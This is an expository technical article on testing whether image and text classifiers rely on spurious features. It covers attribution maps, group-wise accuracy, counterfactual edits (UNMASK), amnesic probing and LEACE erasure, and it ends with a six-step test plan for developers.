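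An attribution that training didn't use can reveal reliance that accuracy misses. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a coloured square to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the colour indicated the digit and another on images with random colours. When the colour matched the digit, the first network scored 99.6% and the second 98.1%. But the pixel with the largest input gradient was on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second.

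The same test was harder to interpret on photographs of faces. Bang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise smiles using data in which hair colour predicted smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on similar data, yet the peak of its Grad-CAM map was never on the mouth. They also trained three networks on balanced data. All three were 92–93% accurate, but the peak was on the mouth in 84%, 39% and 0.2% of images respectively. The last network mostly used the area around the nose, which also changes when someone smiles, so it would look almost as bad as the biased classifier if judged by the mouth alone.

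Explanation methods need testing on models whose reasoning is already known. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same architecture to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many blue pentagons are left of the red circle. In one dataset, all the blue pentagons are left of the circle, so a model can ignore position and count every one. The other dataset has extra blue pentagons elsewhere, which make that count wrong. The model trained with this shortcut scored 100% on its own dataset and 49% on the other. It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve position, but it scored only 8% on some questions with two reference objects.

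A useful explanation method should give clearly different results for these two models. MultiViz placed about 44% of its attribution on the relevant objects for both. MultiSHAP placed more there for the shortcut model, 68.9% compared with 61.6% for the other model. For the shortcut model, EMAP attributed about 60% of a prediction to combining the picture with the question.

Some of these results may describe the model accurately, although Belsare and colleagues treat them all as failures. Counting blue pentagons requires both the picture and the question. On the shortcut dataset, the pentagons the model counts are also the correct ones, so the attribution should fall on them. But two models can use the same objects and apply different rules to them, and a map of important objects doesn't show which rule a model applied.

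### Accuracy by group

Balanced test data show how well a model does when the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and they don't depend on any explanation method. But a summary of the results can still hide a problem. Suppose a classifier of professors and nurses has the following results on four groups of equal size, in per cent:

| Group | Accuracy | Called "professor" | Answer matches gender |
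|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Male nurses | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Female professors | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Female nurses | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 50 |

As in the SHIFT experiment, an answer "matches gender" if it is "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. The classifier's answers match gender exactly half the time, as a perfect profession classifier's would. It also calls 60% of men and 60% of women professors, yet it is 20 percentage points less accurate for women than for men in each profession. The errors cancel in the averages because the classifier wrongly calls some female professors nurses and even more female nurses professors.

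A score designed to measure reliance can miss this too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, propose a spuriousness score based on the groups that break the correlation:

score = |1 − *A* / *A*(clean)|

*A* is the model's accuracy on those groups, and *A*(clean) is the accuracy of a model trained not to use the spurious feature. In the example, those groups are the female professors and male nurses, and accuracy on them is 80%. If a clean model also scored 80%, the spuriousness score would be 0. The score is still useful for detecting the ordinary case, where a model does worse when the correlation breaks. On an artificial text task where Kumar and colleagues could change the spurious feature directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing it.

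Even the full table doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender, because the women's biographies might be shorter or less specific, and so harder for any model to classify. A classifier could also use gender and still be equally accurate for men and women. Suppose that 100 professors work in science and 100 in the arts, and that half of each group are women. A classifier might misclassify 10 of the female scientists, 10 of the male artists, and no one else. It would be 90% accurate for both men and women, but changing the gender in the biographies could change its answer for 20% of the professors.

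### Editing the spurious feature

Comparing each text with an edited version of itself can settle such cases. *UNMASK* automates this, including the search for features to edit. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a pair contains it. Filtering and statistical tests narrowed these to ten.

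GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right answer. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the right answer was unchanged. If the model being tested relied on the pattern, it should give the label associated with that pattern a lower probability after the rewrite.

The label's probability fell reliably for nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a related model. The largest average fall was 15.0 points, for sentence pairs with more than two words in common. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. Both models had trained on the same data, so statistics of that data alone could not have predicted the difference between them.

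The pattern most strongly associated with a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with this pattern as without it. Neither model passed the threshold for this pattern, and *UNMASK* concludes that neither uses it. This is uncertain because the test had only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, and the paper estimates that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect.

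Film reviews served as a negative control. Words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of a positive review, so removing one while keeping the sentiment should change little. None of the five patterns tested on one set of reviews, or the eight tested on another, had a reliable effect. This suggests that rewriting a text doesn't by itself shift the prediction. A long review usually contains other words of praise, so the model could still use "excellent" even if removing it changes little. Editing only the pronouns in a biography could understate reliance on gender for the same reason.

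An edit can also change the right answer by mistake. A person who read 100 of the accepted edits found that 6 had done so, including 5 of the 50 on sentence pairs from MNLI. If 10% of edits changed the right answer and the model's probability fell by 70 points on each of them, the average would fall by 7 points even without any unwanted reliance. The five MNLI failures were borderline, so this calculation is pessimistic, but such errors could account for much of a small effect.

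The same edits can measure how well a correction works. Three versions of deep feature reweighting reduced the average effect of the edits on BERT by 60–62%, leaving more than a third of it. For the version that retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. The worst group had only 87 examples, but that drop still means about 21 fewer correct answers.

One possible reason for this disagreement is that a less confident model shows smaller changes in probability after any edit. If an edit lowers a label's score from 2 to 1 in a two-class model, the label's probability falls from 88% to 73%. If all the scores are halved, the same edit lowers the probability from 73% to 62%, even though the evidence has the same relative weight. A developer can detect this by counting how many answers change and comparing the effect with that of editing a core feature.

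### Why present doesn't mean used

A probe may predict gender accurately from a classifier's activations even if the classifier gives that information no weight. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested the difference by erasing information from BERT's last layer and measuring whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

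| Property | Probe | Most common answer | Words, before | Words, property erased | Words, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could predict both properties well, but only erasing the part of speech harmed word prediction. The random control shows that part of this harm came from removing so many directions (585). When they supplied the parts of speech again and retrained the last step, accuracy returned to 92.7%, so losing the part of speech seems to have caused most of the damage. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction.

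Kumar and colleagues found a problem with using probes to choose what to erase. Even when one feature predicts gender perfectly, a gender probe can also give weight to profession if the two correlate in its training data, because using both separates the examples by a wider margin. Suppose that an activation has two values, *p* for profession and *g* for gender, and that a classifier uses only *p*. Positive values mean "professor" and "male". If the gender probe finds the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), removing that direction changes the classifier's input from *p* to

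0.64*p* − 0.48*g*

The erasure makes the classifier use gender, which it didn't do before. The score for a man with *p* = 0.5 and *g* = 1 drops from 0.5 to −0.16, so the classifier labels him a nurse. Accuracy for his group would fall, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this loss that the classifier had used gender before the erasure.

Kumar and colleagues applied repeated erasure to classifiers they had trained not to use the spurious feature. On MultiNLI (MNLI), accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever the feature and the label were correlated. A drop in accuracy after erasure may therefore mean that the probe removed core evidence. A result with no drop is easier to interpret, although the model might still use information that linear probes cannot find.

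Correlation also makes the probe's accuracy ambiguous. If 80% of professors are men and 80% of nurses are women, a probe that uses only profession will predict gender correctly 80% of the time. Testing the probe separately on professors and on nurses avoids this.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a formula. The formula changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of a concept, such as male and female for gender. The paper proves that the averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, for a broad class of losses. This guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to fit the erasure.

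Average outputs can also be equal for two groups when accuracy is not. In the four-group example, if "professor" counts as 1 and "nurse" as 0, the average output is 0.6 for both men and women, even though the classifier is less accurate for women in each profession.

When the spurious feature and the label correlate, giving men and women equal average scores can even require different scores within a profession. Suppose that 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are professors, the rest are nurses, and a linear score averages 1 for professors and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender. The average score is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Adding 0.6 to every woman's score would make the averages equal, but it would put a typical female nurse closer to a typical male professor than to a typical male nurse. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*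 that if the label and the concept are associated, erasure must either remove all linear evidence about the label or leave some linear evidence about the concept among examples with the same label.

They also measured how well nonlinear probes can recover a concept after LEACE erases it, using AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. For photographs of faces, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. On new photographs, nonlinear probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the image model.

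The chest X-rays in the same paper show that erasing a feature can make a correlated diagnosis harder to predict. He and colleagues erased information about the presence of a chest drain, which often accompanies a pneumothorax. Among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the drain, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. The AUC of a linear classifier for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis kept the classifier's AUC at 0.865, but probes still detected the drain with an AUC of 0.767. Fitting this version requires labels for both the drain and the diagnosis.

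These results show that information about the drain remains available to later nonlinear layers, but not that a diagnostic model would use it. A developer who wants to know whether a model uses it still has to test the model's behaviour.

### A minimal test plan

A developer who uses either an explanation penalty or feature ablation could test the result in six steps:

1. **Set aside test examples from every group before making the correction.** They should play no part in choosing settings. With 100 examples per group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to detect a large failure. If some groups have no natural examples, edited ones can fill the gap.
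2. **Train controls.** Besides the original model, these should include one trained with random marks or, for ablation, one with randomly chosen influential features removed. If the data allow it, the developer should also correct a model that never used the spurious feature, since a good correction should barely change it.
3. **Edit the spurious feature in both directions.** The edits should be as large as the changes the model will meet in use, such as removing a whole coloured patch, because a model can have a zero gradient and still respond to the patch. The developer should count changed answers as well as changes in probability, edit a core feature for comparison, and have a person read a sample of the edits.
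4. **Report accuracy for every group.** The comparison that matters here is between men and women in the same profession, which neither the overall average nor agreement with gender shows.
5. **Use unguided attributions and probes to look for leads.** An attribution may point to another spurious feature, and a probe may show where information remains. Each lead then needs its own edit.
6. **Repeat the edits and group tests after any further training**, because reliance can return through parts of the model that the correction didn't block.
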